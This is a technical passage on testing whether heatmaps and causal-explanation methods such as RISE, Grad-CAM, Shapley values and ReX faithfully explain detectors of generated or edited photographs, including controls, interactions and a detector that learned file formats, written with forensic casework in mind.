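| Heatmap | Advantage on edited images | Advantage on generated images | Match with the edited area |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | 0.459 (five images only) |
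| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.466 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.052 (0.024 to 0.085) | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.112 |
| Central blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.462 |
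| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.380 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

(Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights together across its layers. The region ensemble and the pooling decomposition are the researchers' own methods. The ensemble combines three maps built on patches of similar pixels, and the decomposition splits the model's final summary of the image into contributions from its patches.)

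Methods that alter the image and record the score performed best, and no variant of Grad-CAM passed on either set. On generated images, blurring the area under the central blob lowered the score less than blurring random parts of the image, which makes sense if the evidence of generation is spread over the whole frame.

The detector returned "generated" for only 75 of the 200 edited images. For the other 125, the experiment tested which regions kept an already low score from being even lower, which is not a question a lawyer would usually ask.

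On the earlier version of the detector, where no heatmap passed for edited images, RISE gave no positive values for 96 of 100 images, the same 96 that the detector called real. The detector's score for these images was negative whichever parts were left visible. The researchers concluded that they had been measuring heatmaps of a nearly constant output, and that any ranking of heatmaps applies only to the detector used to produce it.

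They used only blur in the main comparison, which favours occlusion because it also builds its maps by blurring. On the earlier detector they also tried the average colour as a replacement, and the advantage of all three region-based methods changed sign. For one of them it went from −0.755 to 2.359, but the interval around 2.359 ran from −0.15 to 6.56, and a handful of images produced most of the average. The median advantage was slightly negative, and the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images. The other intervals under the average colour also included zero.

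The researchers did not repeat the second replacement on the detector that produced the twelve and eight passes. The paper's conclusion mentions the reversal right after those passes, so readers could easily assume that the passes themselves reversed. The reversal is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on one replacement, but it doesn't show that the ranking from those passes was wrong.

The heatmaps ranked differently when scored on how well they matched the edited area. The region ensemble did best at 0.466, but the central blob, which contains no information about the photograph, scored about the same, at 0.462. Edits in this collection, especially large ones, tend to be near the middle of the image. Occlusion was among the best in the blurring test but scored only 0.256 here. The pooling decomposition passed the blurring test on both sets but matched the edited areas less well than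 the random map. The edge map came first on a different measure, with its brightest point falling inside the edited area 65% of the time.

So a heatmap may outline an edit neatly but reveal little about what lowers the score, or do the reverse. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, similarly conclude that better overlap with the tumour in a scan supports a claim about where the heatmap points, but does not show that the classifier relies more on the tumour. In the colonoscopy study, the researchers changed only the heatmap method, keeping the classifier and its scores the same. Among 172 images with high scores, the heatmap's brightest point fell outside the lesion in 4.1% with one method and 62.2% with another.

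### What counts as one observation

For the disputed photograph, the score drop of 1.1 for the mouth has no sampling error, because the model returns the same score every time. The uncertainty is in how much the result depends on the exact outline, the replacement and the control positions, which the expert can show by varying them. A claim about other photographs, such as "this detector relies on mouths", needs intervals.

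For a claim like that, the unit of analysis is the photograph, because patches of one photograph share its lighting, its compression and the program that made it. Suppose the expert tests 64 patches in each of 100 photographs, for 6,400 measured changes. If all the patches in a photograph behaved identically, treating them as independent would make the interval eight times too narrow.

Photographs can also overlap in content. Kuturin and colleagues' 368 edited images came from only 217 scenes. In a separate run on all 368, they bootstrapped scenes instead of images, and the intervals widened by 5% to 64%. No ranking changed, but one method's deficit against the central blob on small edits was no longer clearly different from zero. The comparison of seventeen heatmaps used images as its unit, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

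In face recognition the problem is worse, because each score compares a pair of photographs. Eighty people with 20 photographs each give 15,200 same-person pairs, and one man's unusual beard could affect 190 of them. *From Measurement to Mitigation* avoids treating pairs as independent by calculating the uncertainty of its recognition rates over five reshufflings of each person's photographs. That is better than calculating it over pairs, but the same 80 people appear every time. Resampling people, keeping each person's photographs together, would also show how much the result depends on who was in the sample.

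Controls work best when the expert compares them within each photograph. Here are invented results for six photographs, with grey patches on the mouth and elsewhere:

| Photograph | Drop at the mouth | Drop elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| F | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average difference is 0.72. If we treat the two columns of drops as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to 1.53, and the mouth might not matter. If we use the six differences, it runs from 0.54 to 0.90. Some photographs react strongly to any patch, and subtracting within each photograph removes that variation. (Six photographs are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a claim about a detector.)

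### Many regions, and results of zero

An expert who tests eight regions at the usual 5% level has about a one in three chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and no region matters. Holm's method corrects for this. It compares the smallest of the eight p-values with 5% divided by eight, the next smallest with 5% divided by seven, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco used it to compare heatmap methods. A gap of 11.6 percentage points between two methods remained significant after correction, while a gap of 1.7 points between two others did not. They warn that their intervals may be too narrow because they had no record of which images came from the same patient.

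In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, two of the earlier detector's 26 uncorrected comparisons across edited and generated images excluded zero, which the researchers note is about as many as chance alone would produce. The later detector's results are much stronger. Twenty of its 34 comparisons passed, whereas fewer than one would pass by chance on average if no heatmap had an advantage. Judging roughly from the published intervals, all twenty would still pass if the 5% threshold were divided by 34. The weakest might fail if resampling by scene widened their intervals by as much as 64%.

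A correction for multiple tests only helps if the expert counts every region tried. Someone who looks at 50 patches, notices that the mouth has the largest drop and then reports a test of the mouth alone has run 50 tests. This matters even for a single photograph, where the scores have no random error, because one of the 50 patches may have an unusually large artefact effect. The expert should write down the regions, replacements and control positions before looking at any effects. To find regions by exploring the data, the expert can choose them on one set of photographs and test them on another.

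A result of zero needs to be interpreted as carefully as a large drop. Using the raw score avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1, but the raw score can also level off. Blurring the whole image helps check for this. If the score still barely changes, no test of a single region could have detected much effect. Kuturin and colleagues flagged such images instead of scoring them.

The expert should first say what size of effect would be negligible, perhaps 0.1 in log-odds. The expert can then claim that a region has no meaningful effect in a class of photographs only if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. An interval from −0.5 to 0.6 wouldn't support that claim, even though it includes zero, because it also includes effects large enough to matter.

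### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains what a model learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this by comparing a trained network's heatmaps before and after randomising its weights. It randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer, then one layer at a time with the others left alone. In the simplest case, a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the explanation is its gradient, (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation.

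Plain gradients passed on real networks, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, which produces sharper pictures. Its maps changed little when the weights were random, which suggested that it was doing something close to edge detection.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, restated the test as a causal question: what effect does the choice of model have on the heatmap? They argued that the task gets in the way. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. In their notation, the effect for an image x is:

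Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

S is the heatmap, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is the random model. The sum covers every task the image could belong to, whereas the original test used only the natural task.

They then created a second task for the digits by deleting the bottom half of some images and training a network to recognise which ones were incomplete. Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, so this version of the test gave no reason to reject the method.

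Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, which seems slightly inaccurate. Each comparison uses the same image with both models, so the image can't account for any difference between the maps. Their experiments still show that the effect of training on a heatmap depends on the task, and that a small effect on one task is weak evidence that a method ignores the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes another case in which the result depended on the set-up. Integrated gradients pass if the comparison accounts for the signs of the values and fail if it ignores them.

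*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that a heatmap that changes when the model's weights are randomised passes the test but is not necessarily correct. It also recommends repeating the randomisation several times, in case two maps are similar by chance.

Attention rollout does well on the blurring test but fails this one. Kuturin and colleagues built their detector from an unchanged, ready-made image encoder and a small network trained on top of it to recognise generated images. Attention rollout uses only the encoder, so its map of an image stays the same if the trained network is randomised or replaced with a classifier for another task. Yet it came third in the blurring test on both sets of images. It finds patches that matter to the score, perhaps because the encoder passes on more information from them,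 but its maps contain no information about what the detector learned to look for.

### Are the metrics themselves reliable?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a set of checks from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater that ranks several heatmap methods, and measured agreement between the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

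They used 10,000 small photographs, a network that classified 86% of them correctly, four heatmap methods and an edge detector. For the faithfulness correlation, they altered 100 pixels one at a time in each image. Alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on what replaced the pixels and whether they included the edge detector. At 0.04, disagreement between images was 96% of what chance would produce. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, for a deletion test that removes the most important pixels first.

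Different metrics also disagreed. Across images, the correlation between faithfulness correlation scores and scores from that deletion test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the heatmap method. In a version that removes the *least* important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods, although its output does not depend on the network. It gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information. A control map can therefore reveal a fault in a metric as well as in a heatmap.

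Low agreement between images may correctly reflect that different heatmap methods work better on different images, rather than a fault in the metric. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the model, the heatmap and the metric as sources of inconsistency, and that they tested only one model. Single pixels are also a harsh test, since removing one from a photograph rarely changes much. Either way, a method's good average over thousands of images gives an expert little guidance about its quality on the disputed image.

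Later researchers have reused these checks on newer metrics. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of them and repeats the warning that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* applies such checks to satellite and aerial images and reports that faithfulness metrics have problems when the evidence for a class is redundant and covers much of the image, as it may well be in generated photographs. Shanklin and colleagues add that even a perfectly consistent metric may measure the wrong thing.

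### Planting a known cause

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a task for which they know the correct heatmap. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Each network was right 99% of the time, which is hardly possible without using the intended object. Each network's heatmaps highlighted the object it was trained to name.

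They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Its heatmaps highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, while an untrained network's heatmaps highlighted both. The trained network was right about 77% of the time, so we can be less sure that it always used the intended photograph. In both experiments, the evidence is mainly example heatmaps that readers judge by eye.

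*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* scores each heatmap by the share of its n brightest pixels that lie inside the lesions, where n is the number of pixels the lesions cover. It compares this score with those for an untrained network and two edge detectors, since bright pixels may fall on a lesion simply because it has sharp edges.

Even when we know where the cause is in an image, the model may not use it. A network might recognise diseased scans from some other feature, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted that feature would score poorly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* therefore recommends reporting the model's accuracy, or another check that it learned the intended cue.

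A forensic laboratory could use the same idea to test its own procedure. It could retrain a copy of a detector on a set of images in which every generated image has a small yellow square in a random place and no real photograph does. It would then add squares to real photographs and remove them from generated images to confirm that the copy's classification depends on the square. If the laboratory cannot find the square using its replacements and matched patches, the procedure is not ready for casework. Success would be less conclusive, because the square is compact, while an image generator may leave traces over the whole picture.

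## Testing regions that act together

An image generator may leave the same trace on the eyes and on the mouth. If one copy of the trace is enough to produce a detector's score, painting only the eyes or only the mouth grey leaves the score unchanged. An expert who tests one region at a time would conclude that neither region matters, although the trace in them is the reason for the score.

### Two models with the same heatmap

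This example uses two toy detectors that respond only to the eyes and the mouth. Both score the intact photograph 4 and score it 0 when both regions are grey. The OR detector scores it 4 if either region is visible, while the AND detector scores it 4 only if both are.

| Painted grey | Drop in score, OR model | Drop in score, AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0 | 4 |
| Mouth | 0 | 4 |
| Eyes and mouth | 4 | 4 |

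In the OR model, testing each region alone shows no effect, and only the joint test reveals the cause. In the AND model, the drops from the single tests add up to 8, twice the largest possible drop in the score, so neither drop can be that region's share of the score.

Shapley values are the same in both models. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the regions are restored to the grey picture one at a time, taken over both orders. In the OR model, the first region restored adds 4 and the second adds nothing. In the AND model, the first adds nothing and the second adds 4. Each region comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is 2. A heatmap with these values predicts a drop of 2 when either region is removed alone, but the measured drop is 0 in the OR model and 4 in the AND model.

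The usual metrics don't solve this problem. Over the three tests in the table, the heatmap predicts drops of 2, 2 and 4. For the OR model, the faithfulness correlation is 1 even though two of the three predictions are wrong. For the AND model, the correlation is undefined because the measured drops are all equal. Infidelity is 2.7 for both models.

A simple subtraction does separate the models:

interaction = joint drop − sum of the single drops

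The interaction is 4 for the OR model and −4 for the AND model. A positive interaction means that either region can substitute for the other, a negative one means that they depend on each other, and zero means that their effects are additive.

The interaction depends on the scale of the score. Suppose two regions each lower the log-odds by 3 and together lower them by 6, from 4 to −2, so the interaction is zero. In probabilities, each region alone causes a drop of 0.25 and both together cause a drop of 0.86, so the same regions look redundant. The expert should therefore calculate interactions from the raw score.

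### Heatmaps on AND, OR and XOR tasks

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested how well common heatmap methods handle such cases in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They trained small networks on 21 logical datasets for which they knew which inputs determined the answer. Every dataset also contained inputs that never affected the answer, which a good heatmap should rank below the needed inputs. The main results come from networks that got every test example right.

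None of the 14 methods consistently scored every needed input above every irrelevant one. Integrated gradients did best, but failed in 26% of examples. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, failed in 45%, Grad-CAM in 46% and the worst method in 53%. Many methods did worse when the answer needed several inputs together than when any one of them was enough, but Grad-CAM did better.

XOR tasks, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one input is "yes", were generally the hardest. A detector that flags faces with a reflection in exactly one eye would follow this rule. Suppose only the left eye has a reflection. If an expert removes it, the detector no longer flags the face. The same happens if the expert instead adds a reflection to the right eye. Making both changes leaves a reflection in the right eye only, so the detector still flags the face. An expert who tested only the joint change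 could miss that the reflections matter, so experts need to test changes both separately and together.

Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scoring pairs of inputs as well as single ones. They built simple classifiers out of the heatmap values to see how well these could reproduce the networks' answers. Classifiers based on pairs did better for all 14 methods, agreeing with the networks 58% to 76% of the time, against 50% to 69% for single inputs. (Some of that gain may come from pairs simply giving the classifier more numbers to work with.)

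The inputs in these experiments were symbols rather than photographs. The researchers expect XOR to be rare in images because one object seldom rules out another. That seems right for naming objects, but a model that detects generated faces might well compare the two eyes.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers know the OR model as the case of two people who each start a fire when either fire alone would have burned down the forest. Under the but-for test, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Neither fire qualifies, because the other would have burned down the forest anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of "actual causality" that handles such cases. *Causes and Explanations* (2001) illustrates it with two lit matches, in one version where either is enough to start the fire and in another where both are needed.

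Applied to a photograph, the account makes a region an actual cause of the score if it meets three conditions:

1. The region really was in the photograph, and the model really gave that score.
2. There is a changed setting for the region, such as grey, that changes the score under some contingency. A contingency is an arrangement of the other regions, which may differ from the actual one.
3. The cause is minimal, so it includes nothing superfluous. Lighting a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because lighting the match meets the second condition without the sneeze.

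(The full definition also requires that the contingency leave the score alone as long as the region keeps its original look. Otherwise the contingency could be doing the work.)

In the OR model, the contingency for the eyes is a grey mouth. With the mouth grey, the score is still 4, and painting the eyes grey as well lowers it to 0, so the eyes are a cause. The mouth is a cause by the same reasoning. In the AND model, painting either region grey alone changes the score.

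*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) quantifies this as a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that have to change before a given one makes a difference. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide it, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so its responsibility is 1. Each region in the OR model therefore has responsibility 1/2, and each region in the AND model has responsibility 1.

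*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity" and cites experiments in which responsibility predicted people's judgements better than a plain but-for model. Responsibility doesn't measure a region's share of the score, so a region with responsibility 1/2 could account for a large drop or a tiny one.

Halpern later tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), so that a contingency can only hold other things as they actually were, which rules out a grey mouth. In the OR model, neither region is then a cause by itself, but the pair is. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies this version to the forest fire and still gives each member of the pair a responsibility of 1/2. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that the change arguably gets the two cases backwards,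 since a joint cause seems to belong where the fire needed both matches. In his 2015 paper, Halpern counts the definition's ability to distinguish the cases as an advantage.

The two versions have the same scores throughout the table and differ only in what counts as a cause. Reporting the score drops for each region alone and for the regions together avoids that dispute.

### How ReX looks for a sufficient set

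*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a program that applies these ideas to images. ReX needs only the model's classifications, so it works on a detector whose internals are secret. It searches for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that the classification stays the same when ReX masks every pixel outside the set but changes if it also masks any pixel inside it.

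It also uses a different measure of responsibility, "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the region. In the OR model, the eyes alone are sufficient, so they get 1. In the AND model, the smallest such set has two regions, so each gets 1/2.

| Measure, for either region | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when only that region is grey | 0 | 4 |
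| Shapley value | 2 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sufficient responsibility (ReX) | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows are reversed because the measures start from opposite ends. Chockler and Halpern's measure starts from the intact photograph and counts what has to go before the region matters. The ReX measure starts from a fully masked photograph and counts what has to come back. The ReX paper proves that sufficient responsibility is just the ordinary degree of responsibility applied to the masked picture. So an expert who reads "responsibility 1" in ReX's output may conclude that the region is enough for the verdict, but not that the verdict needs it. (The paper's description of the algorithm counts masked parts, which would give 1/2 and 1 instead. Its formal definition and worked examples use the size of the sufficient set.)

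The program works as follows:

1. Cut the picture into four rectangles at random.
2. Mask them in every combination. That gives 15 pictures with at least one rectangle visible. One of these is the original, so the model has 14 new pictures to classify.
3. Separate the pictures that keep the verdict from those that lose it, and give each rectangle its responsibility. If the two rectangles on the left keep the verdict only as a pair, each gets 1/2.
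4. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. If the verdict needs two rectangles, ReX leaves one intact while it divides the other, then swaps them. It stops when a piece has fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility.
5. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a map of responsibility for every pixel.
6. Mask the whole picture, then restore pixels in order of responsibility until the verdict returns. The restored pixels are the sufficient set.

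The result is sufficient for that mask, because the program has just checked it, but it may include unnecessary pixels. By default, ReX follows only the smallest combination that preserves the classification at each stage, so a single run can miss a second source of evidence. The 20 random starts partly make up for this. The number of queries grows at worst linearly with the number of pixels, and a typical photograph took about six seconds.

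On ImageNet photographs and a standard convolutional network, ReX's sets covered 3.3% of the picture on average. Sets extracted in the same way from other methods' pixel rankings covered 4.9% with Grad-CAM, 6.5% with LIME, 10.3% with RISE and 40.6% with integrated gradients. On a transformer, ReX's sets covered 16.9%.

Redundancy can make the deletion test misleading. For a photograph of a starfish, ReX produced a map with four separate peaks, each sufficient on its own for the label "starfish". The map did well on the insertion test but badly on the deletion test, because three sufficient areas remain after the first is deleted. The researchers argue that the poor deletion result doesn't show the map was bad.

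### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A sufficient set can leave much of a score unexplained. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, extended ReX to look for several kinds of set.

| Set of pixels | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Keeps the verdict when everything else is masked |
| Necessary | Changes the verdict when it alone is masked |
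| Complete | Both of these |
| 1-complete | Both of these, and gives the original confidence by itself |

Across three models and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, and its 1-complete sets averaged about 53%. Rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM gave 1-complete sets of similar size, at 54% and 59%. So a small patch may be enough for the model's classification, while its confidence depends on about half the image.

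For example, the model classified one full photograph as "washbasin" with 60% confidence. A tiny sufficient set of pixels still produced "washbasin", but with 4% confidence, which was enough to rank first among a thousand categories. The complete set raised the confidence to 76%, and masking that set changed the classification to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original 60% confidence exactly required 82% of the picture, including pixels that lowered the confidence.

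These figures come from object classifiers and are a poor guide to how much of a face a detector needs. A detector with two possible outputs can't return "generated" when it gives that label a 4% probability, unless its threshold is extremely low, so its sufficient sets may be larger.

Kelly and Chockler also found that adding more of the original image can change a model's classification. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird was sufficient for the model to classify it as "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to "newt", and the whole photograph gave "ladybug" again. An expert therefore can't assume that a region sufficient on a grey background will remain so when other parts of the face are visible. For the same reason, a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixels in common.

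Complete sets have also proved useful outside the images they came from. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) took pixel values from the complete sets of scans that a model had classified as showing a tumour. They then shifted pixels in similar scans classified as tumour-free towards those values until the verdict changed. This worked for 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images, within fairly tight limits on how much the image could change. They didn't compare these values with arbitrary ones, so the result may partly reflect how easily the classifiers' verdicts change.

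### Images with several sufficient sets

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) measured how common redundancy is. Their program, MultEX, moves a circular window over ReX's responsibility map to look for additional sufficient sets that don't overlap. They ran it on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a standard convolutional network.

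| Separate sufficient sets found | Photographs, any confidence | Photographs, at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,052 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,216 |
| 3 | 1,048 | 489 |
| 4 | 974 | 135 |
| 5 or more | 880 | 31 |

In 92% of the photographs, at least two separate areas were each enough for the verdict, and in 48% this held even under the stricter rule. If detectors behave at all similarly, a picture with one region that passes the sufficiency test will often have others, and removing only one may have little effect.

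Looking for more than one set can also expose mistakes. In a photograph of a tennis player, two sets that included part of the racket produced the label "racket" with about 0.23 confidence, while a piece of the player's shorts produced it with 0.25 confidence. A program that stopped at one set could have missed the shorts.

The possible number of minimal sufficient sets rises steeply with the number of regions. A detector that needs any four of eight regions has 70 such sets, the most that eight regions allow. Because it always needs four regions, no single region produces its verdict.

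### What depends on the fill and the partition

Every set described here depends on what the program put in the masked area. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) acknowledge that ReX's default mask makes almost every test picture out of distribution. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter sufficient set, which must give the same verdict under several masks. An expert can likewise require the same result with grey, blur and inpainting.

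The results also depend on where the expert draws the region boundaries. If the expert draws the eyes and the mouth as one region, the OR model shows a drop of 4 at the first attempt and no redundancy. Suppose instead that the expert splits the mouth into two lips, and the mouth's evidence counts only when both are visible. With the same detector and photograph, the Shapley value of the eyes rises from 2 to 2.67, and the lips get 0.67 each, or 1.33 for the whole mouth. ReX reduces this problem by averaging over random partitions, but an expert who uses named parts should list them and give the reason for each boundary.

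Sufficient sets also differ from one model to another. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake compared 15 models on 1,000 images, and the average sufficient set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the model. On a photograph of a seashell, one model's set was in a completely different place from the others'. All 15 models had larger sets on average for images they misclassified. This difference may interest developers, but it averages a few percentage points, so an expert can't use it to tell whether a particular classification is wrong.

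### A procedure for casework

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that finding the smallest sets among thousands of pixels is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Experts who divide a face into a handful of named regions can often avoid this difficulty by testing every combination.

| Regions | Single removals | Pairs | All combinations |
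|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 256 |
| 12 | 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

These numbers are for one replacement. Using three replacements triples them, and control patches add more queries. At half a second per query, testing all combinations of eight regions with three replacements takes about six and a half minutes.

1. **Add groups to the written plan.** If there are too many regions to test every combination, choose the groups before looking at any scores. Good candidates are matching parts, such as the two eyes, and parts that one edit would probably have changed together.
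2. **Mask everything.** If the detector still returns "generated", the empty set is already sufficient with that replacement, and keep-only tests can't show anything.
3. **Remove each region alone, then the pairs or planned groups.** Calculate the interactions, and cover areas of the same shapes elsewhere as a control.
4. **Keep each region or group and mask the rest.** This tests whether it is sufficient.
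5. **Check that the result is minimal.** If removing three regions changes the verdict, test all six smaller groups inside that group. Putting back one region at a time isn't enough, because a single region may change the verdict even when a pair containing it doesn't.

Here are some of the 64 results for the photograph of the woman, again invented, with grey as the replacement and a threshold of 0:

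| Painted grey | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | Generated |
| Mouth | 4.0 | Generated |
| Eyes | 1.9 | Generated |
| Eyes and nose | 1.4 | Generated |
| Eyes and mouth | −0.5 | Real |
| Everything except the eyes | 1.2 | Generated |
| Everything except the mouth | 0.8 | Generated |
| Everything | −1.0 | Real |

Greying the mouth has no effect by itself, but it lowers the score by 2.4 once the eyes are grey. With grey as the replacement, the eyes and the mouth are each sufficient. Neither is necessary alone, but together they form a necessary set. If grey patches of the same two shapes on a cheek and the background leave the score at 3.6, the amount of grey doesn't explain the change of verdict.

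In the row for the eyes and nose, the separate effects of 2.1 and 0.5 add up to the joint effect of 2.6, so the interaction seems to be particular to the eyes and the mouth. If it came instead from a ceiling on the detector's score near 4, losing some evidence might make no difference until enough had gone, and many pairs would look redundant.

How many combinations the expert needs to test depends on the claim. One combination with a clear effect beyond its controls is enough to show that a region can affect the score. To say that the mouth has no meaningful effect, the expert must compare the scores with and without it for every arrangement of the other five regions, which makes 32 comparisons per replacement. With 20 regions, that would take more than half a million comparisons, so the expert should stop at the end of the planned list and limit the claim to what was tested, for example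 "no group of up to three regions that included the mouth changed the score by more than 0.1".

In a keep-only test for face recognition, the expert leaves the eyes visible in both photographs and paints the rest of both faces grey. The large shared grey area may raise the photographs' similarity whoever is in them, so the expert should also run the test on pairs of photographs of different people as a control. If those pairs also score above the threshold, the original match doesn't show that the eyes are sufficient.

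## From the model's score to the photographed world

If the results for the woman's photograph hold up under every replacement and control, the expert can say that the detector's verdict depended on her eyes and mouth. The lawyer wants to add that somebody manipulated them or that an AI system made them. Experiments on the detector can't support that claim by themselves, because they all start with the finished file, and the dispute is about how the file was made.

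### From the event to the score

A photograph passes through several stages before a detector gives it a score, and each stage affects the next.

| Stage | What may have happened to the woman's photograph | What can investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | She stood in front of a camera, or no such scene took place | Witnesses, other photographs of the scene |
| First file | A camera or an image generator produced the picture | The original file, records from the device or the generator |
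| Later history | Somebody retouched the eyes, or a website shrank and re-saved the file | Earlier copies, traces of editing or compression |
| Detector's input | Software cropped and resized the file | Comparing the file with the pixels that reach the model |
| Score | The model computed 4.0 | Replacing regions |

Replacing the eyes shows how the detector's score responds to a change in its input. It doesn't change how the original image was produced, and different processes can produce the same pixels. Unusually smooth skin around the eyes could come from an image generator, a retoucher, a phone's portrait mode or heavy compression. If the detector responds to smoothness, replacing the eyes could lower the score by 2.1 in all four cases.

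Cropping can also hide an edit. Kuturin and colleagues' detector shrinks each photograph until its shorter side is 336 pixels and then keeps only the central square. An edit near the end of a long photograph can't affect the score, so a low score is no evidence that this part is unedited.

Papers on explanation sometimes skip these stages. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, tested whether highlighted regions influence a detector's classification, but they describe those regions as "found to be manipulated".

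### A detector that learned file formats

Kuturin and colleagues took their 169,751 real photographs from a marketplace that had re-saved every upload in the WebP format. Their 16,776 generated images came from ten image generators, and they stored these as JPEG files. They split the collection so that no product appeared in both the training and the test images, a sensible precaution against a detector memorising products.

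They measured performance with PR-AUC, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the generated images a detector finds and what share of the images it flags are generated. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.09 here because 9% of the test images were generated. The first detector scored 0.9999.

The researchers then re-saved the generated test images as WebP and ran the same detector on them. Its PR-AUC fell to 0.7254, because most of its near-perfect result had come from telling WebP from JPEG. Re-saving might also have erased the generators' traces, so the researchers ran the same images through five public detectors as a control. Their scores changed by at most 0.07, some up and some down. The public detectors did poorly on these images to begin with, so the control shows only that re-saving isn't destructive in general.

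The obvious repair is to re-save the generated training images as WebP too. It didn't work.

| How the researchers prepared the training files | Generated images in the test | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | JPEG | 0.9999 |
| As collected | Re-saved as WebP | 0.7254 |
| Re-saved the generated images only | Re-saved as WebP | 0.9976 |
| Re-saved the generated images only | JPEG | 0.6732 |
| Resized and re-saved both kinds in the same way | JPEG | 0.892 |

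The detector in the third and fourth rows looked excellent on re-saved files. On generated images in their original format, it gave a median probability of 0.0004 that the image was generated, and it caught only 24.7% of them. The researchers conclude that it had learned to recognise their own re-saving program. Treating both kinds of image alike helped far more. In a follow-up with three training runs per version, it alone raised PR-AUC by 0.176 on average.

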